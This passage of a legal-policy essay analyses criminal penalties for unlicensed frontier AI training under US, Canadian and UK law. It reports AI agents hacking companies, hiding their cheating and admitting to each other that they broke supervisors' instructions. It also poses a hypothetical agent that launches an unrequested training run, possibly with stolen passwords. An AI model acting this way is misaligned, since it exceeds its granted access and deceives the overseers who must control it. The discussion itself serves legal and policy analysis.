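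The agents had compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk reports that they also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations from outside test environments. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error gave the model internet access.

All of these incidents happened during tests, so a law that punished only forbidden deployment would have done little about them. That makes them good evidence for regulating models before release. They are weaker evidence for prison sentences, because even a recklessness standard requires that someone saw the risk and ignored it, and the sponsors don't identify such a person. But an executive who repeated the same kind of test after July, with the same weak isolation, would find it hard to claim she didn't know what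 could happen.

Sanders and Casar also contend that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have taken no meaningful steps to honour their safety commitments. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause its scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing systems they could not operate safely. Casar told reporters that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, and he has complained that the average food truck is more heavily regulated than advanced AI.

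A company that keeps such a promise may fall behind one that breaks it. A criminal ban would bind all American developers, so a cautious company would no longer have to choose between safety and its position in the domestic market. It would also punish the people who decide to break it. A chief executive might treat a fine as a business expense because shareholders bear it, but she would have to serve a prison sentence herself.

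The Los Angeles Times quotes two AI company employees who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and doesn't want companies to gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support carries some weight because the bill could stop their employers' main projects. If the press accounts of the penalty are right, though, their bosses would face a greater risk of prison than they would.

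The sponsors' only argument for a maximum of 20 years rather than five is that it resembles the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Would the bill ban models already in use?

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies build today. In their 23 September release, the sponsors wrote that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits, and either one would make a system illegal.

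He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he thinks the word "automate" leaves no such doubt.

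The word "automate" is less clear than he suggests. The banned trait is the capacity to automate the *process* of AI research and development. A model that writes code while people choose the experiments automates only part of that process, and a court might require more before sending anyone to prison. Courts also give little weight to sponsors' press releases. Even so, an executive who relied on this argument would take a serious risk, and the other traits may be just as broad. For example, a ban on systems that can deceive humans, read literally, would cover a poker program that bluffs.

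The sponsors may not see all of this as a flaw. In the same release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI replacing humans in developing new AI, so he seems to want it to cover some current systems. He has also said it would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide also expects the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

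Casar's two aims are compatible only if developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. A general-purpose model that answers medical questions may also write code for AI research, and its developer may not be able to remove one ability without damaging the other. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expect companies to alter some models and keep using them.

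Schlangen's objection is most serious when applied to the criminal penalties. Unless the law gave companies time to comply, a company that already had a model with a listed trait would violate the ban on possession as soon as the ban took effect. Its chief executive could be prosecuted for a model that was legal when she approved it. Legislators could avoid this by giving companies a fixed period to report and modify their existing models, and applying the prison term only to people who recklessly fail to do so in time.

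### Objections to banning superintelligence at all

Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of when a model has become superintelligent. He wrote this 13 days before the sponsors introduced the bill, which includes a legal definition. Whether a model meets that definition would still depend on the choice of test, as the comparison of 100 tasks shows.

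Raus would prefer to enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking, intellectual property theft and privacy breaches, and to add narrow new rules where those laws fall short. The attack on Hugging Face shows how large that gap might be. The main federal computer crime law punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, so if no employee intended OpenAI's agents to break in, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone to charge under it.

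He also expects China to ignore any such ban, leaving American companies behind firms such as DeepSeek. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for other countries. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Raus notes that Alex Sobel, a British MP, has proposed similar legislation in the UK.

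Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously but objects to how much power the bill would give the federal government. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in fiscal year 2025 but says such comparisons don't prove an AI regulator would fail.

Its warning about politicisation is more persuasive. The President can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and the new department's decisions would affect who was committing a crime. An administration could refuse a charter to a company it disliked, and the company's leaders would then risk prison for work their competitors could do lawfully. A right to challenge the refusal in court would reduce this danger if the court could decide quickly.

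Even some AI safety campaigners have not endorsed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

### The bill's prospects

The bill was unlikely to pass in 2026. Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In November the bill was still in committee. It lapses if it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

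By November Casar was also calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress, which he thought might win some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition. The drafters of a smaller bill would have to define it and decide whether to keep the 20-year maximum sentence.

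### The 2024 Senate bill and forbidden deployment

Section 9 of the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, S. 5616, would set a maximum prison term of 10 years, but only for knowingly deploying a prohibited model. Nobody could go to prison under the bill for training one, however large the training run.

The 2024 bill covers fewer acts than the Sanders-Casar bill but possibly more people, because it applies to any individual, with no exception for junior staff. An engineer who published a model's weights despite knowing about a prohibition could receive 10 years in prison, even if his chief executive had told him to do it. If he worked for a chartered company, the Sanders-Casar bill might not apply to him directly, but his chief executive could face 20 years.

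The older bill would also be easier to enforce in court, because the government's prohibition would help prove knowledge, as a stop order would under the FRONTIER Act. But it leaves a large gap for models that never reach the public. Suppose the company in the opening case finishes its model, finds that it can do most of the work of designing a successor, and uses it to do so on its own machines. Nobody risks prison under S. 5616, because the company has not deployed the model. The Sanders-Casar bill counts internal use as deployment, and the model's ability to automate research is probably one of the traits it bans.

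S. 5616 lapsed in January 2025, when the Congress in which Senator Romney had introduced it came to an end.

### Canada's separation of offences and crimes

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have separated regulatory offences from crimes punishable by prison. It would not have required a permit to train a model.

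The regulatory offences included failing to assess the risks of a "high-impact" system and failing to keep the required records. A company could be fined up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Individuals could be fined but not imprisoned. Taking proper care to prevent the breach was a defence.

The act reserved prison, for up to five years less a day, for more serious conduct. It would have banned developing an AI system using personal information that the accused knew or believed came from an offence. An engineer who knowingly trained a model on stolen medical records could therefore have gone to prison, whatever the size of the training run. Because the maximum sentence was a day short of five years, the accused would not have had the constitutional right to a jury trial, which applies in Canada when the maximum is five years or more.

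It would also have been a crime to make a system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then happened. The same maximum would have applied to anyone who released a system intending to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss followed.

These conditions make a prison sentence easier to justify than a missing permit does. But releasing a dangerous system would become a crime only after somebody had suffered harm, which is too late if the danger is the kind of catastrophe that Sanders and Casar fear. Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

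### The penalties compared

The entries for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act follow the narrower press accounts of who could go to prison.

| Bill | Act | Person | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building or deploying superintelligence | Certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | Reckless | 20 years |
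| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | The same | Reckless | 20 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing a system of 10^25 operations or more during the pause | The same | Reckless | 20 years |
| S. 5616 | Deploying a model that the government has prohibited | Any individual | Knowing | 10 years |
| S. 5616 | Any other breach | Any individual or entity | None stated | None; up to $1 million a day in civil penalties |
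| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Breaking duties on high-impact systems | Company or individual responsible | None, but proper care is a defence | None; fines only |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Developing or using AI with unlawfully obtained personal information | Any individual | Knowing or believing | 5 years less a day |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Releasing a system that causes serious harm | Any individual | Knowing or reckless | 5 years less a day |
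| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Releasing a system that causes substantial economic loss | Any individual | Intent to defraud the public and cause the loss | 5 years less a day |

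## Which people would be liable, and how their guilt would be proved

Suppose Congress makes it a crime for any person to begin a training run above 10^26 FLOP without a permit, and the company in the opening case starts its 90-day run without one. Five people have a part in it:

- A research lead designed the run and calculated that it would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A colleague told him that the agency still had questions about the permit, but he didn't ask what they were.
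- A compliance officer applied for the permit and knew that the agency hadn't decided. To avoid delaying the launch, she wrote to everyone that the permit was in hand.
- An infrastructure manager assigned the 50,000 chips. He knew the run was large, but another team handled permits and he never thought about them.
- The chief executive approved the $270 million budget. She left permits to the compliance officer and didn't ask about this one.
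- An engineer read the compliance officer's message, believed it and submitted the job that started the run.

Courts developed the responsible corporate officer doctrine for strict liability offences, so the table treats the two together.

| Person | Knowing | Reckless | Strict liability with the responsible corporate officer doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Not guilty, because he believed there was a permit | Not guilty, because he had no reason to doubt it | Guilty, because he started the run himself |
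| Research lead | Probably not guilty, unless he was wilfully blind | Guilty | Guilty if he had authority to postpone the run |
| Infrastructure manager | Not guilty | Not guilty, because he never considered the risk | Arguable, because he controlled the chips but not the permits |
| Compliance officer | Guilty of causing the engineer to start the run | Guilty | Guilty |
| Chief executive | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty unless she was powerless to prevent it |

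### Causing and aiding the crime

The engineer did what the statute forbids, but under a knowing standard he committed no crime, because he thought the company had a permit. That seems to help the compliance officer, because she didn't start the training run herself and a person can't normally aid a crime that nobody committed.

Federal law closes this gap. Someone who wilfully causes another person to do a prohibited act is punishable as if she had done it herself, even if the other person is innocent. The prosecutor would have to show that the compliance officer knew there was no permit and wanted the run to go ahead. Her wish to avoid a delay would be good evidence that she wanted it to. If she had misread an email from the agency and honestly thought it had approved the run, she wouldn't be guilty under a standard that requires knowledge.

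The infrastructure manager gave the most practical help, since the run could not start until he assigned the chips. But an aider has to intend to help with the crime, and he didn't know there was one. If he had assigned the chips after seeing a letter in which the agency said it had not decided on the permit, he could be as guilty as the compliance officer.

### Conspiracy and wilful blindness

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, at least one member must also take a step towards carrying it out, though the step itself can be lawful. Suppose the compliance officer tells the research lead that the permit hasn't arrived, and he replies that they should start anyway because the agency will have approved it by the time they finish. If the compliance officer agrees and reserves the chips the next morning, the conspiracy is complete, and both are guilty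 of it even if a power cut prevents the training run from starting.

The maximum sentence for this kind of conspiracy is five years in prison, or the maximum for the planned crime if that crime is a misdemeanour. Conspirators can also be guilty of each other's crimes. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held a man responsible for tax offences that his brother had committed as part of their joint plan, although he had taken no direct part in them. If the compliance officer sent the agency a false list of chips to hide the run, the research lead might be guilty of that false statement without having read it. The engineer would not be guilty of it, because he never agreed to anything unlawful.

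Without such a conversation, the prosecutor could try to prove that the research lead was wilfully blind, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court defined the term in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

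The research lead knew the agency had questions, but it is unclear whether this made him think it highly probable that there was no permit. His failure to ask is weak evidence that he took a deliberate step to avoid finding out. The case would be much stronger if he had told the compliance team to stop forwarding the agency's letters to him. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor would not have to prove either point, only that the research lead saw a substantial risk that there was no permit and unjustifiably ignored it.

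### Dotterweich and Park

To convict a chief executive who neither knew of the breach nor suspected it, a prosecutor would rely on a doctrine that goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. The government charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The drugs included tablets of digitalis, a heart medicine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*.

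The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts. He had no personal connection with the shipments, according to the case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), but he ran the business and had given staff general instructions to fill doctors' orders.

An appeals court overturned the conviction, holding that only the company could be guilty unless it was a front for Dotterweich. The Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four. The offence was a misdemeanour that required no awareness of wrongdoing, and the majority held that it covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. The majority thought it fairer to place the risk on people who could find out about the drugs than on a public that could not protect itself. It declined to list which kinds of employee had such a share, and trusted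 prosecutors, judges and juries to decide sensibly.

Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal, and that a court should not convict an officer who neither took part in an act nor knew about it unless Congress had clearly provided for that. His objection applies well to a permit law that refers only to "any person". Drafters who want to hold uninvolved executives liable could answer it by saying so in the statute.

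The defendant in the second case, *United States v. Park* (1975), was John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Late the next year, its inspectors found similar conditions in a Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated.

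Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on all five counts and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored the verdict. It held that prosecutors cannot rely on an officer's senior title alone and must show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so.

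An officer can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The 1970 letter weakened that argument because it had warned him that his system was failing, and largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

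Three justices dissented. Justice Stewart agreed that an officer could be guilty for failing to take proper care, but thought the trial judge had not explained this to the jury. In his view, the instructions amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they considered him guilty.

The chief executive in the example is in much the same position as Park. She had the authority to hold up the budget until she saw the permit, and she delegated the permitting to a compliance officer who failed at it. If the agency had already warned her about an earlier unlicensed run, a jury would have little sympathy for her relying on the same officer again. Without such a warning, a jury could still convict her but might hesitate.

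The infrastructure manager is a harder case. He could have stopped the run by refusing to assign the chips, but checking permits wasn't part of his job. If company rules had required him to see a permit number before assigning more than a certain number of chips, he would also have been responsible for checking that the run had a permit.

The doctrine helps a prosecutor much less when the statute requires knowledge. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned a waste company president's conviction for knowingly having hazardous waste transported to a site that lacked the right permit. It did so because the trial judge had let the jury treat the president's responsibility for the business as a substitute for proof that he knew. If the statute in the training case required knowledge, the prosecutor would likewise need evidence of what the chief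 executive knew.

The penalties in the food and drug cases were also far lighter than those in the AI bills. The statute in *Park* allowed up to one year in prison for a first offence, and up to three years for a repeat offence or an offence committed with intent to defraud or mislead. The closest match in the AI bills is the Center for AI Policy's misdemeanour of using or improving a frontier model without a permit, which carries up to a year. Mowshowitz mentions no mental element for it. A court would probably refuse to apply the doctrine to a felony carrying 10 or 20 years unless Congress had expressly removed the need to prove fault.

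### Knowledge split among several people

A company can break the law even if all its staff act honestly. Suppose the compliance officer checks an early plan for a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, correctly concludes that it needs no permit, and tells the team that everything is in order. A month later, the research lead enlarges the run to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. He takes her message to mean that the company has a permit, and she doesn't know that he has changed the plan.

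A research lead may know that a training run is above the limit, and a compliance officer may know that the company has no permit, without either knowing both facts. Neither would then be guilty of a knowing offence, even if a court pooled their knowledge to convict the company.

A recklessness standard helps the prosecutor only if somebody was aware of the risk. The research lead made the run nearly 80 per cent larger after the compliance officer had checked it, so he may have realised that her answer no longer applied. If he didn't, he was careless at most, and the prosecutor would have nobody to charge unless the statute punished negligence or imposed strict liability.

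The law could prevent this by requiring one named person to sign a statement before each large run giving its estimated FLOP and its permit number. The signatory would have to find out both facts or sign without checking, and signing without checking would be good evidence of recklessness. Since 2002, US law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison.

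### Assurances from lawyers and orders from managers

The engineer's best evidence is the message in which the compliance officer wrote that the permit had been obtained. It shows that he didn't know an essential fact, though it isn't a separate defence. The message would help him less if he had also seen the agency's refusal letter, because a jury might not believe that he trusted her.

Mistaken legal advice is less useful as a defence. Suppose a lawyer tells the research lead that he can leave out the computation used to generate training text, which would bring his total below the limit, but a court later decides that it counts. Under an ordinary knowing standard, his mistake about the law would not excuse him, because he knew how much computation the company was using and that it had no permit. If the statute punished only wilful violations, honest reliance on the lawyer would usually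 prevent a conviction.

A defendant who says he relied on a lawyer's advice would have to show that he told the lawyer all the important facts and followed the advice in good faith. He would also have to reveal the advice to the prosecutor. That can be difficult for an employee, because legal advice to a company is confidential and usually only the company can agree to disclose it. If the company refuses, he may have to persuade a judge to let him use the advice in his defense.

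Following a superior's orders is not a defence. If the chief executive tells an engineer to start the training run and the engineer knows there is no permit, both are guilty. The engineer could plead duress only if someone had threatened him with death or serious injury; the threat of losing his job is not enough. The order could still reduce his sentence, because the federal sentencing guidelines recommend less punishment for people with a minor role and more for those who organised the crime.

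### When an AI agent starts the run

Suppose the research lead asks an AI agent to find ways to improve a model's programming scores and gives it access to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. On Friday evening the agent queues a full-size training run on all 50,000 chips, though nobody told it to.

The prosecutor can't charge the AI agent, because it isn't a legal person. If the research lead had told it to train the largest model it could, he would count as having started the run himself, using the agent as a tool. Without such an instruction, the prosecutor has to show what the agent's supervisors knew or disregarded.

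Under a knowing standard, the prosecutor would have to prove that a supervisor knew the agent was going to start a run of this size, or found out afterwards and let it continue. The second would often be easier to prove. By Sunday evening the chips would have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5 per cent of the 10^26 limit, which they would not reach for another eight weeks. Somebody would almost certainly notice 50,000 busy chips before then. But a law that punished only beginning a run might not cover a supervisor who discovered it on Monday and left it going. Drafters could fix this by making it a crime to begin or continue the run.

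Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor would have to show that a supervisor was aware of a substantial risk that the agent would start an unlawful run, and gave it the means to do so without justification. The best evidence would come from the company itself. If the agent had already started two smaller training jobs without approval, and the research lead had read about them but left its access unchanged, a jury could conclude that he had ignored the risk. If the agent had never done anything similar before, he might only have been careless.

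Events in 2026 make it harder to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to disobey. Axios reported that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Those messages don't prove that any supervisor knew about the conduct, and they may help the supervisors by showing that it was forbidden. But an executive who read about the attack would know that instructions alone may not restrain an agent. The prosecutor would still need evidence that she recognised a risk of unauthorised *training*, not just of hacking.

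METR's finding about the acceleration of Anthropic's models suggests that AI also does more of the research that leads to training runs, but it does not show how often agents launch large runs without approval. If agents come to launch most runs, many cases will involve no engineer who submitted the job, and prosecutors will depend more on evidence about who set the agents' permissions.

Under strict liability and the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the infrastructure manager would be the obvious defendant, because he could have limited how many chips the agent could use. He would have a stronger case if he had set a limit of 500 chips and the agent had used stolen passwords to get round it. He could then argue that he was powerless to stop it, since the Court in *Park* accepted that the law does not demand the objectively impossible. The prosecutor would reply that he should have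 noticed the agent using another 49,500 chips.

For training runs with a permit, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would produce evidence of whether a supervisor had considered the danger. Mowshowitz explains in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* that the agency would score each application partly on its protection against the model escaping during training, and would also consider the developer's plan for responding to unexpected capabilities, including a complete halt. A supervisor who signed such a plan and then ignored it would struggle to deny that she had considered the danger.

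### How the government would find an unlicensed run

Permit applications tell the agency where to look, so to find a company that hasn't applied, it would have to start by tracking chips. The 2024 model bill provides for tracking high-performance AI hardware, though Mowshowitz wanted it to specify which hardware counts. The bill also requires a form for each transfer of a covered chip. A register of the hardware, combined with these forms, could show that somebody had gathered 50,000 chips at a site with no permit or registered training plan.

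The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 would give officials less information. It would require the owner of a "covered data center" to report its location and the owner's name, but not who uses the machines or for what. A data centre is covered if it can theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. The company's 50,000 chips can perform half that, 5 × 10^19, so a data centre containing nothing else would not have to be reported. Yet at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, and a data centre just below the reporting threshold could do so in about 29.

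Whether the chips fall below the reporting threshold also depends on the numerical precision officials use to measure their speed. The bill counts both integer and floating-point operations but doesn't specify the precision. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers. Counted that way, the same 50,000 chips would reach 10^20 operations a second, and the owner would have to report them.

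Cloud companies know more about their customers. The Senate bill would require them and sellers of advanced chips to check the identity of foreign customers. They would have to collect the customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owners, and identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. But the bill counts any company organised under US law as a "United States person", so the checks don't apply to the company in the example. A foreign developer could avoid them by renting the chips through an American subsidiary. The 2024 model bill goes further in one respect, by having the agency judge applicants for hardware permits partly on how well they check and control their customers.

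Even without special checks, the cloud company's bill is useful evidence. At full speed, 50,000 chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would stay under the 10^26 limit only if they averaged less than 26 per cent of full speed. A prosecutor with the bill and a reliable estimate of the chips' average speed could therefore show that the customer had probably exceeded the limit. The defence could answer that the chips were serving users of an existing model, not training a new one. Records of the chips' work would usually resolve that dispute.

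A developer could make guilt harder to prove by renting 5,000 chips from each of 10 cloud companies, so that none of them would see the whole run. Jules Robins, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that someone could train a frontier model without collecting specialised chips at all. He compares this to SETI projects, which used volunteers' home computers to search for radio signals from space. Mowshowitz shares the concern but expects the method to be very inefficient and hard to extend to dangerous models for some time.

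### Connecting the run to a person

The scheduler's log would probably show which account submitted the job, when, and for how many chips. Other records would show who wrote the training settings, who approved the chips and who signed the budget. A prosecutor could use these records to show what each of the five people did, but would need emails, messages and witnesses to prove what they knew.

An account name also doesn't prove who used the account. Several engineers may share one, and an AI agent may work through the account of the person who set it up. The company could avoid this doubt by giving each agent its own account and requiring a named person to approve any training job above a certain size. A permit law could make both measures compulsory.

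The compliance officer's lawyer would certainly argue that "in hand" in her message is ambiguous, since it can mean that the company has the permit or that she is dealing with the application. The prosecutor might answer with her reply to the engineer. If he wrote "so we can start?" and she wrote "yes", the innocent meaning becomes hard to believe.

The government must also prove that there was no permit. It could call an official to testify that a careful search of the agency's records had found none. Federal evidence rules allow a written certificate instead if the prosecutor gives notice and the defendant doesn't object in time.

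Staff who delete records could face a longer sentence for that than for the training run itself. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, an engineer who improved a model without a permit would face at most a year in prison. Destroying a document, such as the scheduler's log, to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years.

### Protection for staff who report

Many investigations would probably begin with an employee, since insiders can explain what the machines are doing and who knew about it. The 2024 model bill would protect whistleblowers, which Mowshowitz welcomes without describing the details. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill has no such provision, so employees who reported violations would depend on other laws for protection.

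The compliance officer may qualify for the protection that California's frontier AI law gives to staff who manage critical safety risks, but an engineer who only submits training jobs may not. The engineer could rely on the state's general labour code, which bars employers from punishing staff who report a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government. Protection in other states varies. It is also a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate deliberately against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. A prosecutor has to bring the case, so this law may not get the engineer his job back.

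An engineer might fear a lawsuit if his report included the company's training settings. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. That immunity would cover sending the settings to the agency but not posting them online.

None of these laws gives him immunity for his own part in the run. If he learns on the 60th day that there is no permit and reports it at once, that supports his claim that he hadn't known. If he had known from the first day, he would be reporting his own crime. He could ask for an agreement not to prosecute him in return for his testimony. Such agreements are the usual way for prosecutors to "move up the chain", as Mowshowitz hoped they would. The compliance officer would be a weaker witness, because the chief executive's lawyer could point out that she had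 lied to everybody.

A permit law could offer more certainty by promising immunity to the first employee who reports an unlicensed training run before the agency discovers it. The Justice Department's antitrust division already offers leniency on similar terms to individuals who report cartels. Drafters would have to decide whether to exclude the person who organised the crime. Whether the threat of prison discourages reporting also matters to the choice between punishing people and punishing companies.

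### The right to stay silent

The Fifth Amendment lets all five people refuse to answer questions if their answers could help convict them. The company has no such right and must hand over its records when it receives a valid subpoena. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him, though the prosecutor may not tell the jury that he produced them. The compliance officer could therefore decline to explain her message but could not withhold the company's copy of it.

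The Fifth Amendment does not bind private employers, so the company can order the engineer to talk to its lawyers and dismiss him if he refuses. What he tells them is normally confidential, but the company can decide to disclose it. A company that wants lenient treatment has a reason to tell prosecutors what he said, so he may need his own lawyer before he talks.

If a witness refuses to testify, the government can compel him to by granting him immunity. Prosecutors then can't use his answers against him, or use them to find other evidence against him, except to prosecute him for lying. They can still prosecute him with evidence they obtained independently of his testimony.

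The duty to apply for a permit could raise a Fifth Amendment problem if someone applied late. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register, because registering would have meant admitting a crime. A lone developer 60 days into an unlawful run, unlike a company, could make the same argument about a form that asks when training began. His argument would be weaker for the original application, since asking for permission before starting is not a crime.

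### Runs started abroad

Courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but those words alone would probably not cover a French engineer working in Paris. Congress could extend the offence to American citizens and companies wherever they work, as it has in some export rules.

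Cloud computing makes the location of a training run less obvious. If an engineer in San Francisco submits a job to chips in Norway, he begins the run in California, so a prosecutor has a good argument that the law applies. If he is in Oslo and uses chips in Texas, the computation takes place in the United States. A statute that referred to beginning a run "from, or on computers in, the United States" would clearly cover both cases.

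The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 instead covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States". That test works for deployment, since it covers foreign developers who offer their models to Americans. It would work badly in a law on training, because an unfinished model usually has no users. A developer could argue that its model was outside the definition throughout the training run, wherever the chips were.

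The government would also have to bring the accused to court. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, punishable by at least a year in prison. Britain and the EU do not make it a crime to train a model without a permit, so a British or French court could refuse to send the engineer to the United States. A prosecutor might still get him extradited if he had also committed fraud, for example by lying to an American cloud company about who was renting the chips. Otherwise she could charge him and wait for him to travel, but he could avoid arrest by staying at home.

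## What other licensing crimes show about personal punishment

Under American and British law, people can already be imprisoned for running a reactor, keeping a deadly virus, moving other people's money or experimenting on a human embryo without a licence. The maximum sentences for lacking a licence alone range from two to 10 years. Crimes involving atomic weapons and the smallpox virus carry the longest terms, from 25 years to life.

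| Act | Mental element | Prison term | People covered | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, owning or using a nuclear facility without a licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | Anyone in the US | Very rare |
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life | Anyone, including some people abroad | Very rare |
| Possessing a listed pathogen or toxin without registration | Knowing possession | Up to 5 years | Anyone | Rare |
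| Running an unlicensed money transmitting business | Knowingly running the business | Up to 5 years | Those who run, supervise or own it | 20 convictions in the first eight months of fiscal 2026 |
| Creating, keeping or using a human embryo without a licence (UK) | None stated, but proper care is a defence for licence holders | Up to 2 years | Anyone | Apparently never against a researcher |
| Doing something with an embryo that no licence can allow (UK) | None stated | Up to 10 years | Anyone | Apparently never against a researcher |

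### Nuclear facilities and atomic weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars anyone in the United States from building, owning or using a reactor or a plant for producing nuclear material without a federal licence. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets a maximum prison sentence of 10 years for wilfully breaking this rule, or attempting or conspiring to break it.

No private person can get a licence for an atomic weapon. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to "knowingly participate in the development of" one outside the government's programme. The minimum sentence is 25 years and the maximum is life.

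Sanders and Casar describe their bill's 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The comparison is loose, because the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for helping to develop an atomic weapon. The same part of the act has a 20-year maximum for miscellaneous breaches committed with intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Without that intent, the maximum for those breaches is two years.

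The sponsors don't cite a statute and may have had a different one in mind. The federal criminal code sets a 20-year maximum both for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme and for most unauthorised dealings in nuclear material.

The comparison also depends on which part of the bill a defendant breaks. The ban on superintelligence resembles the ban on atomic weapons, since nobody can get permission for either. Training a large model without a charter is more like running a reactor without a licence. The Atomic Energy Act allows half as many years in prison for the reactor offence as the AI bill would for training without a charter. It also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, whereas recklessness would be enough under the AI bill.

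Congress raised the penalties for weapons over time. Until 1969, a person who wilfully broke the weapons ban without hostile intent faced at most five years in prison. The maximum then rose to 10 years, and Congress added the 25-year minimum in 2004, half a century after it passed the act.

Few people have ever faced these charges. In 2010, prosecutors accused Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, of conspiring to help Venezuela develop an atomic weapon. His supposed Venezuelan contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to lesser charges and was sentenced to five years. Convictions under a related law on nuclear materials are a little more common. *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal prosecutions, lists 12 in fiscal 2025.

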